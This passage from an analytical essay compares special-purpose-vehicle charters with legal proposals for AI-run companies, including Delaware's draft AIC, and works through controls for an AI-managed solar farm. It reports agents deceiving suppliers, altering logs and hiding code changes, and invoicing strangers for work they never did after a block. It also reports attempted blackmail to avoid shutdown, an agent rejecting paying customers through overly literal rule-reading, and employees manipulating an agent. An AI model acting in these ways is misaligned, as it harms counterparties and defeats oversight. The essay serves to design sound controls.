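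Supervisors also don't see everything. The project company writes its own budget, and Oncor reported on its own compliance. An engineer can question the cost of resurfacing but does not review every purchase or repair. Lenders can accept this partly because a road or power plant changes slowly, and most large decisions about it can wait 30 days for an answer.

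## Proposals to house AI systems in purpose-bound companies

A lenders' engineer can take weeks to review a toll road's budget, but an AI system that runs a shop may change prices every day. Andon Market, a small store in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 to test how much of a retail business an AI agent can manage. (An AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one.) Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the agent sets prices, manages the inventory and hires employees.

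Lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several kinds of company for AI agents. Most proposals would give the agent a company with its own property and debts, but they differ on how much to restrict what the company does.

### An ordinary LLC

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that software could direct a company under existing American law. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but an LLC needs no directors, so its owners can agree that the company will do whatever a program decides. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) summarizes Bayern as arguing that the rules for forming an LLC don't explicitly require a human to act.

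By Brensing's account, another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, warned in response that "algorithmic entities" would help people evade responsibility and break the law, and would weaken democratic control. He wanted legislators to stop algorithms from setting up companies without adequate human oversight.

Brensing thinks later rules have partly addressed this concern, including an American law that made companies report who owns them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the Treasury has since exempted companies created in the United States from that requirement.

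Bayern and LoPucki disagreed more about what the law should allow than about what it does allow. An AI agent that runs an ordinary LLC faces almost no limits on its activities unless the owner writes them.

### A human-controlled company above an AI-run one

Brensing, an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, proposes a structure of two companies. An AI system runs one, which signs contracts, owns assets and sells services. A holding company owns and directs that company, and can veto decisions or shut the system down. A person with fiduciary duties controls the holding company. Brensing favors Cyprus or Malta because companies there can serve as directors of other companies, and he is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

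The lower company's charter has a purpose clause, but it works very differently from an SPV's. Half of the net profit goes to research, legal work and "political advocacy for AI governance and potential recognition of artificial entities", and the company keeps the other half for "capability expansion and operational stability". The charter bans weapons work, human rights violations and anything that contradicts the United Nations' development goals.

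Brensing's charter forbids a few activities and permits the rest, whereas an SPV's charter permits only one. His company could therefore run a café, a hotel and a hedge fund. The profit rule also gives the company a growing budget for expanding what its AI system can do and for campaigning on the legal status of such systems.

The charter includes some outside checks. The company reports publicly every quarter, keeps secured logs of its significant decisions and has an outside auditor test its compliance every year. A breach of the bans automatically suspends the AI system's authority, as does "systematic deviation" from the purpose clause "without justification". An occasional deviation, or one that the company can justify, therefore doesn't trigger automatic suspension.

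Changing the purpose clause requires a public procedure with a consultation and an external review. This is stricter than what most charters require, but nobody outside the group can veto a change the way a mortgage lender can veto changes to an SPV's charter. The main deterrent to changing the clause is damage to the company's reputation.

Brensing also wants to protect the AI system from people, because he aims for cooperation between people and AI systems rather than human control. He counts an arbitrary shutdown as a form of misuse, and the design is meant to discourage it. But a person who hesitates to shut the system down because of the publicity is a weaker safeguard against drift.

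In Brensing's design, the holding company is ultimately liable. Since it is also a limited company, anyone the AI system harms can normally collect only what the two companies own. Brensing replies that judges can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold the owners personally liable if the owners set up the structure to avoid their legal obligations.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues start from a different problem. It may be impossible to tell which AI system caused an accident. In their opening story, a user in 2030 lets an agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in systems from several other companies. Months later, the FBI arrives because one of the systems has been using a defense contractor's network. By then, some of the systems no longer exist.

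One proposed solution is an "algorithmic corporation", or **A-corp**, which people own and AI systems run. A public registry lists the company's owners, along with cryptographic keys that let outsiders verify the company's actions. The owners give a master key to a managing AI, which can then issue "tokens", digital permissions that allow other AI systems to do specific things for the company. One token might let an agent view network settings without changing them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100.

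If the permissions are in the registry, a supplier can check an agent's token before accepting an order. Suppose the company that owns the Ohio office block were an A-corp, and its purchasing agent held a token for orders of up to $10,000. If the agent tried to order $3 million of hotel ovens, the order would fail the supplier's check. With only the purpose clause of an ordinary SPV, the parties would have to argue about the order afterwards.

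Under the proposal, an A-corp cannot plead that one of its agents acted ultra vires, or beyond its authority. The law doesn't recognize individual agents, so whatever an agent does under the A-corp's identity counts as the company's own act. If an agent with permission only to look at network settings breaks into a neighbor's network, the company is liable.

These permissions protect the company from its junior agents but do much less to protect the owner from the managing AI, because whoever holds the master key can make the company do anything lawful. If the managing AI ordered the ovens itself, the order would go through. A legislator or an owner could presumably limit the master key too, but Arbel and colleagues don't propose a restricted purpose for the A-corp.

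Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives instead. An AI system needs money and computing power to achieve anything, and it would get both through its A-corp, so it has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals and to avoid lawsuits that would drain the company's funds. They expect A-corps that share their keys carelessly to lose their money and close, and the survivors, over time, to behave like single agents with consistent goals.

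Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent goal may still differ from the owner's, and they suggest two responses. The owner could take out the money and close the company. If the company is doing well, the owner might instead let the AI systems spend some of its assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. A lender to an SPV would see that salary as the kind of diversion of assets that the SPV's charter is meant to prevent.

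Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability for A-corps, partly to encourage people to use them. They doubt that voluntary use would be enough, because a pedestrian can't check an AI-driven car's credentials before it hits them, and a money launderer may not want to check an AI's credentials. They would eventually require AI agents that act in public to do so through A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do.

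### A mandate for an AI system with no owner

The Delaware, Brensing and A-corp designs all assume that somebody owns the company. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. They compare the system to a ship, which a court can seize and sell under maritime law to pay a claim, even if the ship's owner is overseas or hidden behind shell companies.

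Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can assemble differently for each purpose. They suggest one such bundle for a "chartered autonomous entity", which would have the right to continue indefinitely, own property and make contracts. It would have duties to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid harm to wider systems and maintain itself.

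In principle, the duty to keep to a mandate is the closest equivalent in these proposals to an SPV's purpose clause, but it appears only as a phrase in a list. The definition doesn't specify who writes the mandate, how narrow it has to be or who can change it. A "flexible" version drops the duty. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the chartered version might resemble a for-profit company and the flexible one a non-profit. The comparison seems backwards, since most for-profit companies can enter any lawful business and charities usually have to keep to a stated purpose.

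A "temporary" version has no right to continue indefinitely and must delete itself under specified conditions. An SPV also normally winds up after it has repaid its notes, but a trustee and a servicer handle the last payments. Someone else would need to confirm that a system had deleted itself.

Elsewhere in the paper, Leibo and colleagues discuss how to make penalties effective. A regulator could require an AI system to hold registered capital or insurance, and could revoke its registration if it caused harm. They warn that a penalized system might copy itself and register again, just as some business owners escape debts by closing one company and opening another. They suggest recording which system created which, so that a system cannot hide an earlier offense by registering again.

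### One compartment for each use

Okuno and Okuno (2025) propose a series LLC, a company divided into legally separate compartments called series. According to Brensing, a master LLC would administer the AI model, and each use of the model would have its own series, with its own assets, debts and operating agreement.

Suppose one series uses a model to keep accounts for restaurants and another uses the same model to order supplies for hospitals. If the hospital series owes $2 million because it ordered the wrong equipment, its creditors cannot take the restaurant series' money. An SPV that issues several series of notes can separate them in much the same way.

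This design comes closest to the SPV's rule of one activity for each entity. But it separates the debts more thoroughly than the risks, because every series depends on the same model. A fault in how the model reads invoices could cause losses in every series at once. Separate series could still help victims, because each one's operating agreement could require it to hold enough money to cover its own kind of accident.

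### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

The most detailed proposal, produced by a Delaware committee, is the June draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial program in which a state committee can exempt participants from particular Delaware rules. During the trial, the owner would have to be an organization formed in Delaware.

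The trial also limits who can be an AIC's customer. An owner may test its idea only with a "counterparty", and the draft's definition of that word leaves out individuals. Andon Market sells to shoppers, so it could not join in its current form.

#### Limits on activity

An AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking. But unlike an ordinary Delaware LLC, it must include a "reasonably detailed description of the nature, purpose, and scope" of its business in its founding certificate. Its powers extend only to what is necessary or convenient for that business.

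Suppose an AIC's stated purpose is to buy spare parts for delivery vans and resell them to garages, and its agent starts speculating on the price of diesel. Several people could act:

- The owner loses its protection from liability if it caused or allowed the speculation and knew, or should have known, that it was outside the stated purpose.
- A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general can ask a court to dissolve the company.
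- The official who runs the sandbox can suspend the owner's participation immediately and order the company to close.

Creditors' right to go to court improves on Delaware's corporation law, which gives a lender no remedy when a company exceeds its powers. But the draft also treats outsiders as knowing what is in the certificate, and it has no rule like section 124 to keep unauthorized contracts valid. A broker who sold the diesel contracts might therefore be unable to enforce them. If judges read the draft that way, it would bring back the old ultra vires rule and its risks for suppliers.

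The owner can amend the stated purpose at any time without anyone else's consent, which makes it a weak limit. An owner who wants to speculate on diesel can first amend the purpose to allow it. The approved sandbox application is a second limit, because the state can also suspend an owner for activity outside the application, and each new idea needs a new application. That limit would disappear if Delaware later made AICs permanent without the sandbox.

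#### Capital

At the start, the owner must provide at least the minimum cash that the secretary of state sets. After that, the AIC must hold at least that minimum in cash, and its total assets must exceed its debts plus the minimum. It cannot pay its owner anything that would take it below those levels.

Suppose the minimum is $250,000 and the spare parts company owes $200,000 and has $600,000 of assets, including $300,000 in cash. It meets both tests, and it could pay its owner $50,000. Then its agent sells faulty brakes, and the company owes a fleet operator $1 million as a result. Its debts are now $1.2 million, so it needs more than $1.45 million of assets and is about $850,000 short.

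It is unclear whether the owner has to supply that $850,000. The draft protects an owner if the company had enough capital at the time of the harmful act, and this company did. But the owner must also add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, the duty would make the owner pay for the brakes and cancel most of the protection. It resembles the Cherryland Mall's promise to stay solvent, and a judge might enforce it just as literally. The drafters could fix this by stating whether the duty covers losses that arise after the company was properly funded.

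#### Logs

The AI agent must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The owner must keep the business records of the test for at least two years after it ends and show them to the state on request. The draft's definition of a record includes everything the agent receives as input or produces as output, and few SPVs keep records that complete.

The public and the AIC's creditors would not see these records. Under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not cover records that participants submit to the state, and Quinn treats this exemption as the main question about transparency. A creditor could ask a court to dissolve an AIC for straying from its purpose, but would have trouble detecting the violation without access to the records.

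#### Suspension and sunset

Applicants have to swear that they have the technical ability to shut down their AI agent. If the state suspends a participant, the participant can appeal to the committee that oversees the sandbox, but the draft rules out a further appeal to the courts.

Each test must finish within 24 months. The sandbox closes 30 months after it starts, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law unless legislators extend it.

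An AIC would also have to wind up if its owner went bankrupt, because a bankrupt owner loses its membership and an AIC cannot exist without a member. Lenders, by contrast, want an SPV to carry on after its sponsor fails. For an AI-run company, the Delaware rule has the clear advantage of preventing the ownerless system that worries Leibo and colleagues. But it would expose the AIC's customers to the owner's failure even if the AIC were healthy.

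### The people behind the Delaware draft

Delaware announced the plan nationally on July 14 in a Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. In it, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that AI agents will do business whatever legislators decide, and that if the United States offers no accountable legal form, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

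John Nay and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez both have an interest in the plan. Nay is chief executive of Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Under the draft, the secretary or someone the secretary chooses would run the sandbox. The secretary would also set the minimum capital, chair the committee that admits applicants and hears appeals, and appoint two more of its ten voting members.

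Delaware also has a financial interest in creating AICs. Taxes and fees on companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". But at the draft's annual tax of $1,000, even 10,000 AICs would add only $10 million a year.

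The Fortune article lists too little capital, fraud and willful violations of law as exceptions to the owner's protection. It omits the June draft's exception for business outside the stated purpose, the provision most like an SPV's. The omission may just be for brevity, but a reader of the article would not learn that an AIC had to keep to a purpose.

The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that "anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company." When a reporter asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he chuckled and said "fair enough", but added that he didn't believe a company would do that in practice.

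The proposal was still a draft on November 19, when Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee for the sandbox, has said that legislators will not consider the proposal until 2027. Because it creates a tax and fees, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

### The case against a separate legal person

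Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, argues that states could make AI systems legal persons but should not do so now. Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that ordinary companies are groups of people, so a court can usually trace a company's decisions to someone. An AI system with its own legal personality could let its makers "hide behind synthetic fronts".

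Chesterman draws on Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who objected in 2017 to a European Parliament proposal for "electronic persons". If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Chesterman adds that AI systems don't need personhood to trade. American law already accepts contracts that software makes for its user, and treats the software's mistakes as the user's.

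This objection applies with some force to Delaware's draft, because Zeberkiewicz describes the liability shield as the incentive to join. Without an AIC, a business that used an agent to sell brakes would normally be liable for the sale. The capital rules partly address the objection, since an AIC would own some assets, but how much they help depends on a minimum that the secretary of state has yet to set. A minimum of $250,000 might cover losses from a bad batch of brakes but not from a fatal crash.

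Brensing replies that responsibility is already hard to assign, since an injured person may have to work out whether the developer, operator or data supplier was at fault. A company created to be liable for the system would give that person one defendant to start with. That would help, provided the victim could also sue the people behind the company, but Delaware's draft would often protect them.

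Chesterman would first strengthen existing law with traceable code, strict duties of oversight and financial security against possible harm. Companies built around AI systems could follow if necessary, as long as any limit on liability was transparent and subject to the usual rules. A narrow company with enough capital and a liable owner could meet most of those conditions, so his objection is mainly to the liability shield.

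### The proposals against the SPV checklist

The table compares the five designs with the seven characteristics that S&P looks for in an SPV. The entries for the series LLC are based on Brensing's summary, which covers only that design's main features.

| Characteristic | Brensing | A-corp | Chartered entity | Series LLC | Delaware AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted objects and powers | A few banned activities | Only for junior agents | Duty to keep to a mandate | One use per series | Stated purpose, which can be almost anything lawful |
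| Limits on debt | None specified | Spending caps for junior agents | None specified | None specified | No cap, but assets must exceed debts plus a minimum |
| Independent directors | None, but a human-controlled parent has a veto | None | None specified | None specified | None, but the state can suspend |
| Limits on merger | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |
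| Limits on amending the charter | Public procedure and outside review | None specified | None specified | None specified | Owner can change the purpose alone |
| Separateness | Separate company with yearly audits | Own property, keys and registration | Own property and contracts | Separate assets and debts | Separate company, but no separateness covenants |
| Security over the assets | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified | None specified |

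Some of the gaps matter less than they seem to. Security over the assets protects lenders, so an AI-run company that borrows nothing doesn't need it. A ban on mergers would still be useful, because if an AI-run company merged with an ordinary one, the agent could continue in a business whose charter allowed anything.

The lack of a lender also leaves a gap in enforcement, since an SPV's lender enforces the charter to protect its own money. In Brensing's design and the A-corp, the owner has the most direct control over the company and may profit when it goes outside its purpose. Delaware adds a state official as an enforcer and gives creditors a right to sue.

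None of the five designs gives an outsider with money at stake a veto over changes to the company's purpose. Delaware could add one with a single sentence requiring, for example, the consent of an insurer that would have to pay for the agent's mistakes. But joining the sandbox is voluntary, so an owner who disliked the condition could put the same agent in charge of an ordinary LLC.

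## Whether the limits would hold for an AI-run organization

Suppose an owner turns down the ordinary LLC and agrees to run an AI agent inside limits like an SPV's. Whether those limits would hold depends on six premises, which fare differently for a vehicle that holds car loans, a company that runs a toll road and a company with an AI manager:

| Premise | Passive SPV | Project company | AI-run company |
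|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can list the permitted acts in advance | Mostly | One budget year at a time | Only in a simple business |
| A breach leaves a trace | Usually, though perhaps in someone else's records | Usually | Yes, if the manager cannot edit the log |
| Someone who would lose by a breach looks for it and can act | Partly | Yes, for breaches that hurt the lender | Only if the company has a lender, insurer or regulator |
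| The entity does not search for gaps | True of the vehicle, not of its sponsor | Doubtful | Doubtful, and it depends on the model |
| The penalty reaches whoever decides | Through the guarantor | Largely | It reaches the owner, not the AI |
| No one behind the entity can quietly change it | Not reliably | Mostly | Not without new safeguards |

A company can survive the failure of some of these. For example, if a bank will refuse a forbidden payment, it matters less whether anyone could punish the manager for making it.

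### A solar farm with an AI manager

A company might own a single 20-megawatt solar farm that cost $25 million, with $14 million of that supplied by a lender. Because of nights and clouds, the farm averages a quarter of its capacity, so it produces 43,800 megawatt-hours a year. At $50 each, they bring in about $2.19 million. Running costs take $600,000 and loan payments $1.2 million, leaving the owner about $390,000.

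An AI system manages the farm. It hires contractors to clean and repair the panels, orders parts, bills the utility that buys the power and reports to the lender. A human director signs the few documents that the manager can't. The charter lets the company own and operate this farm and nothing else, and the loan agreement adds ten covenants:

| Covenant | When a check is possible | Who or what checks it |
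|---|---|---|
| Pay only firms on an approved list | Before the act | The bank rejects other payees |
| Spend at most $60,000 a month without the lender's engineer agreeing | Before the act | The bank stops payments at the limit |
| Take on no new debt and give no guarantees | Before the act, mostly | Banks require the human director's signature |
| Sell only power that the farm has produced | Before the act | The sales software accepts only metered output |
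| Use only the approved AI model and instructions | Afterwards | The firm that hosts the system sends the lender a daily record |
| Keep a full log of the manager's actions | Afterwards | An accountant compares it with bank statements |
| Inspect every inverter twice a year | Afterwards | Contractors supply dated photographs |
| Pay fair prices to the owner's other companies | Needs judgment | The engineer compares quotes |
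| Maintain the farm as a careful operator would | Needs judgment | The engineer visits |
| Deal honestly with suppliers, neighbors and the grid operator | Needs judgment | A reviewer compares messages with the facts |

(An inverter converts the panels' current into the kind the grid uses.)

A bank can check payments against a list of approved payees without understanding solar power. The AI developer Anthropic used a similar control in its San Francisco office, where an AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent could research suppliers and prices but had no access to a payment system, so a person had to check every purchase.

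With software like this, someone has to settle questions that lawyers prefer to leave open. The law professor Hughes (2024) writes in *Robots, Markets, and the Value of Deal Lawyers* that asset-backed deals often create value through legal ambiguity, and that automated platforms can change the consequences of that ambiguity. A payment filter can't apply words like "convenient or advisable", so before the farm pays a firm that inspects panels by drone, a person has to decide whether the firm belongs on the list.

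The ban on debt is easier to get around. Suppose an inverter fails, and the manager wants a $150,000 replacement without waiting for the engineer. It emails a supplier on the approved list and agrees to pay $10,000 a month for 15 months. With some savings elsewhere, spending stays within the monthly limit, and no bank has lent anything. But the company now has a new creditor, which the covenant was meant to prevent. American law generally accepts contracts that software makes for its user, so the missing signature may not help the lender.

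The manager had little reason to hurry. If the farm has eight inverters, losing one cuts output by 15 megawatt-hours a day, worth $750. Waiting two days for the engineer would cost $1,500, and a month's delay would cost only $22,500. Because delays cost so little, the manager of a solar farm can ask a person about nearly every large decision.

### Listing what the company may do

The founding documents of a passive SPV can list nearly everything it will do, at least until its mortgages need managing. A project company's activities can't be listed that far in advance, so its lenders approve a budget every year. Whether such limits would hold for an AI-run company probably depends more on the kind of business than on who manages it. The solar farm might need 30 approved payees, but a shop free to choose its own products would soon need to pay suppliers who weren't on its list.

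The startup Andon Labs, which builds AI-run businesses to see how they behave, tested models with fewer restrictions in late 2026. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists 15 real online businesses that AI models invented and ran, all of which lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000, a bank account and a debit card for each one. The models could not contact strangers to sell to them, and they had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

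| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $256 |

The losses exclude the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little. It applied the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers and even a Santa actor who was available in time.

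Astra's result suggests that a manager that reads any short list of permitted acts strictly may be safe but useless. This is a serious problem for a shop, where somebody has to find customers. It matters less for the solar farm, because the panels keep producing power if the manager does nothing for a week, and the utility has already agreed to buy that power.

A manager can also break the law while doing what looks like ordinary business. In Project Vend, an employee asked the shop to fix a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Claudius and the AI agent that supervised it were ready to agree when another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, which bans such contracts. A shop's purpose clause would probably have allowed a deal to supply food, and a payee list would not have stopped it, since the other party was a customer. The solar farm's fourth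 covenant would block the equivalent deal, a promise to sell next January's power at today's price, because the software accepts only power that the farm has already produced.

### Records that nobody has time to read

Breaches by a passive SPV usually show up in a record, although finding a car loan pledged to two lenders can require comparing both lenders' lists. At a project company that builds a road, an engineer can also inspect the road for breaches. An AI manager could leave a fuller record than either kind of company, because software can store every message it reads or sends.

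The manager might tamper with that record. Case studies from Anthropic include AI agents that altered records and hid changes to code. The farm's lender can reduce this risk by having the hosting firm copy each message straight to storage that the manager cannot access. Those copies still won't include what a contractor tells the owner over the phone.

The length of the log is a bigger obstacle. If the manager sends 400 messages a day, the log grows by 146,000 messages a year. A person reading one a minute would need more than 2,400 hours, which is longer than a normal working year. The lender could read a random sample instead. If 1% of the messages contain a false statement, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them and takes five hours to read. But if the manager makes only one serious false statement all year, the same sample has about a 0.2% chance of including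 it. Since a sample that reveals habits will probably miss a single act, the lender still needs the bank to block the worst acts in advance.

The reader also has to recognize a false statement. "Another supplier has quoted us $900" looks ordinary in an email, so somebody has to look for the quote to find out whether it exists.

### Breaches that the lender would like

The farm's lender has $14 million at stake, so it has good reason to look for problems. It could also replace the manager more easily than a power plant's lender could replace the plant's operator, because another AI system could take over within days if the lender held the passwords and contracts. For most breaches that threaten the loan, an AI-run project company could therefore be monitored about as well as an ordinary one, and better than a passive SPV whose trustee has no duty to investigate before a default.

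But some breaches make a lender richer. Andon Labs has evidence of this from *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation that puts a model in charge of a vending machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In September 2026, Andon Labs tested three new models, giving each $500 and running the simulation six times. GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428 on average, Grok 4.7 (from xAI) with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235.

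Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

A vending machine business has a very narrow purpose, and all these acts fall within it. The deception would have made a lender to such a business safer, because cheaper stock leaves more money for loan payments. Only the suppliers lost, and a real supplier wouldn't have access to the log.

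Suppliers can sue an AI-run organization that lies to them, as they can sue any dishonest customer, but this helps only those who know about the lie. It would be better to give somebody else a reason to look for lies. A regulator could set standards for how an AI manager treats its suppliers, as the Texas regulator did for Oncor's customers. An insurer that had to pay suppliers' claims would also want to read the manager's emails.

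### A manager that looks for gaps

Nobody inside a passive SPV looks for gaps in its charter, although its sponsor may. The managers of a project company have some reason to look for them, since they may please the owner by overpaying the owner's construction firm. At General Growth, the owner found that nothing in the SPVs' documents stopped it from secretly replacing their independent managers.

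An AI manager might search for ways around its limits much faster than a human manager would. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the providers blocked it. The block stopped its emails, but the model then did something worse. It used the payment company Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also reported cases in which its models had worked around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact.

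The comparison with Bottleneck Labs is imperfect, because it gave its agents almost no rules and told them only to make money, whereas the solar farm's manager has one job. But one job can also be a problem if it is set as a goal to maximize. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that when researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective" in tests, it seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants.

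A purpose clause limits what a company may do, while an objective is what its manager is supposed to pursue. The two can be equally narrow and still have very different effects. The solar farm's owner would do better to tell the manager to run the farm within its covenants and approved budget than to tell it to maximize the farm's income.

Other evidence suggests that AI managers often follow rules. In Andon Labs' 15 businesses, all 12 sales came through Google advertisements, so if any model broke the ban on contacting strangers, it gained no sales by doing so. When a sign-up form asked for a birth date, Fable refused to enter a false one, while Neon entered made-up dates twice. Because models differ in this way, the lender should approve the particular model, as lenders to a power plant approve its operator. Even so, 77 hours of good behavior is weak evidence of how a model would behave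 during a loan that might last 20 years.

A limit can also fail without anyone looking for a way around it. Claudius had been giving too many discounts, so Anthropic put a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, above it as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the full price of the sale. Anyone monitoring a covenant that capped only discounts would have seen an improvement, because the covenant would not have covered refunds or credits.

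The solar farm's spending limit is harder to get around because it covers every kind of payment. If the engineer reviewed the accounts once a month, a manager that went badly wrong could waste about $60,000 before anyone noticed. That is roughly 15% of the owner's surplus for the year, which would hurt the company but not ruin it.

### Punishing the owner for what the AI did

When a property SPV breaks its covenants, the penalty falls on a guarantor, who usually controls the people who made the decision. Managers of a project company can lose their jobs, and its owner can lose the project. It is much less clear what would count as a penalty for an AI manager.

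Arbel and colleagues argue that a penalty deters an AI system only if it falls on the system that misbehaved and sets back that system's goals. They also cite experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown, which suggests that even a correctly targeted threat might backfire. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behavior in the original blackmail tests.

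Their answer, the A-corp, deters AI systems only if they want its assets and plan ahead to keep them.

The solar farm needs less than that, because its owner chooses the manager and has $11 million in the farm. Suppose a serious breach would cost the owner $2 million, and closer supervision would cut the chance of one from 5% a year to 1%. The supervision would save the owner an average of $80,000 a year, so the penalty gives the owner a reason to pay up to that much for it, even though the AI manager doesn't feel the penalty itself.

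Penalties stop working if the owner has little to lose. Each of Andon Labs' 15 businesses started with $1,000, and a limited company with only $1,000 cannot pay for the damage from a fire. Nor can a penalty make an owner prevent a breach they could not have foreseen. For such breaches, the company needs controls that act in advance, and enough capital or insurance to pay for any harm they fail to prevent.

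### A new manager under the same charter

Since the General Growth bankruptcy, some lenders have negotiated notice periods for replacing an SPV's independent managers. A project company often needs approval from its lenders for a new operator.

An owner can replace an AI manager without changing its name. The AI shop manager Claudius began as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and later ran on Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with new tools and instructions. The changes helped, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But someone who read only the shop's charter would not have known about these changes, or about changes that made the manager worse.

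The solar farm's fifth covenant deals with this by having the hosting firm send the lender a daily "fingerprint", a short code calculated from the software and its instructions that changes if either is edited. This works well if the hosting firm holds a complete copy of the model. If the manager runs on a developer's own servers, the lender has to trust the developer to report changes.

Freezing the manager for 20 years would be dangerous too, because somebody will eventually find a security flaw in it, or the developer will retire the model. The lender could allow urgent repairs at once and make other changes wait for a test. The engineer could run the old and new versions on the same 200 past decisions about the farm and compare the results. If the versions differ on three decisions, the engineer can review them in an afternoon, but with 40 differences the lender would in effect be deciding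 whether to approve a different manager.

People can also take over an AI manager by talking to it. While Anthropic's staff were voting on a name for the chief executive agent, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that part of the organization had voted for a particular name. Claudius ended up announcing that an employee called Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive of the business, and Anthropic had to restore Seymour Cash to the job. Nobody had amended anything, so a fingerprint would have shown no change. The solar farm's manager should accept changes to its instructions only through a channel that requires digital signatures from both the owner and the lender.

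### One model behind many companies

Suppose the solar farm's owner has 40 such farms, each in its own SPV with its own lender, bank account and charter. On paper, the companies are separate enough to satisfy any lender, but the same AI model manages them all.

Each of the 40 farms has a 1% chance a year of a serious management failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more farms fail in the same year is about 1 in 20,000. But if the cause is a shared fault, such as a tendency to misread a certain kind of safety notice, all 40 could fail together, with a chance of 1 in 100. The risk for a lender to one farm is the same in both cases, but a lender to all 40, or an insurer that covered them, would be much more likely to face many losses at once if the fault were shared.

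Human managers raise a milder form of this worry. Some independent managers sit on the boards of hundreds of SPVs but make few decisions.

Having one AI agent supervise another may not help if both run on the same model. Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' shops and cafés as having a lead agent that acts as chief executive and other agents that handle purchasing, customers and deliveries, much like a company in which several people could object to a bad idea. In Project Vend, however, the supervising agent, Seymour Cash, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it denied. Anthropic found that it shared many of the blind spots of Claudius, the agent it supervised, as might be expected when both ran on the same model. The two also spent whole nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

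Splitting up the work was more successful. Anthropic added an agent that only designed and ordered custom merchandise, and credits the agent's better results partly to the clear division between its job and Claudius's. This modestly supports giving each agent a narrow purpose, although the evidence comes from one office shop.

Shared management could also make the companies less separate. If one system held the memories of all 40 farms, it could move a scarce spare part from a healthy farm to a failing one without recording a sale. A bankruptcy judge might later struggle to determine which farm owned the part. Each farm should have its own copy of the manager, with its own memory and log, and should contract with the other farms as it would with unrelated companies.

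It is harder to tell whether the copies would cooperate in ways nobody asked for. Andon Labs found no collusion in four Vending-Bench games in which GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ran competing machines at the same location. Copies of one model might predict each other's behavior more easily than these three different models could, and so keep prices high without exchanging a message. A better test would repeat the games with three copies of the same model and compare the prices.

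The lender's easiest precaution is to ask which model manages the farm and how many other borrowers use it. The lender could also insist that a different developer's model review the log. Models from different developers may share some faults because their training overlaps, but a second model is more likely to catch the first model's mistakes than the first model is when checking itself.

### Charters that everyone keeps

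Companies can also do damage together while each keeps to its own charter. Suppose 500 solar farms, each producing 20 megawatts, sell their power at the market price, which can fall below zero on a sunny afternoon when supply exceeds demand. Each AI manager sensibly switches its farm off when the price turns negative. If all 500 react within the same few seconds, the grid loses 10,000 megawatts, more than any single American power station can produce. The price then jumps, and the farms switch on again.

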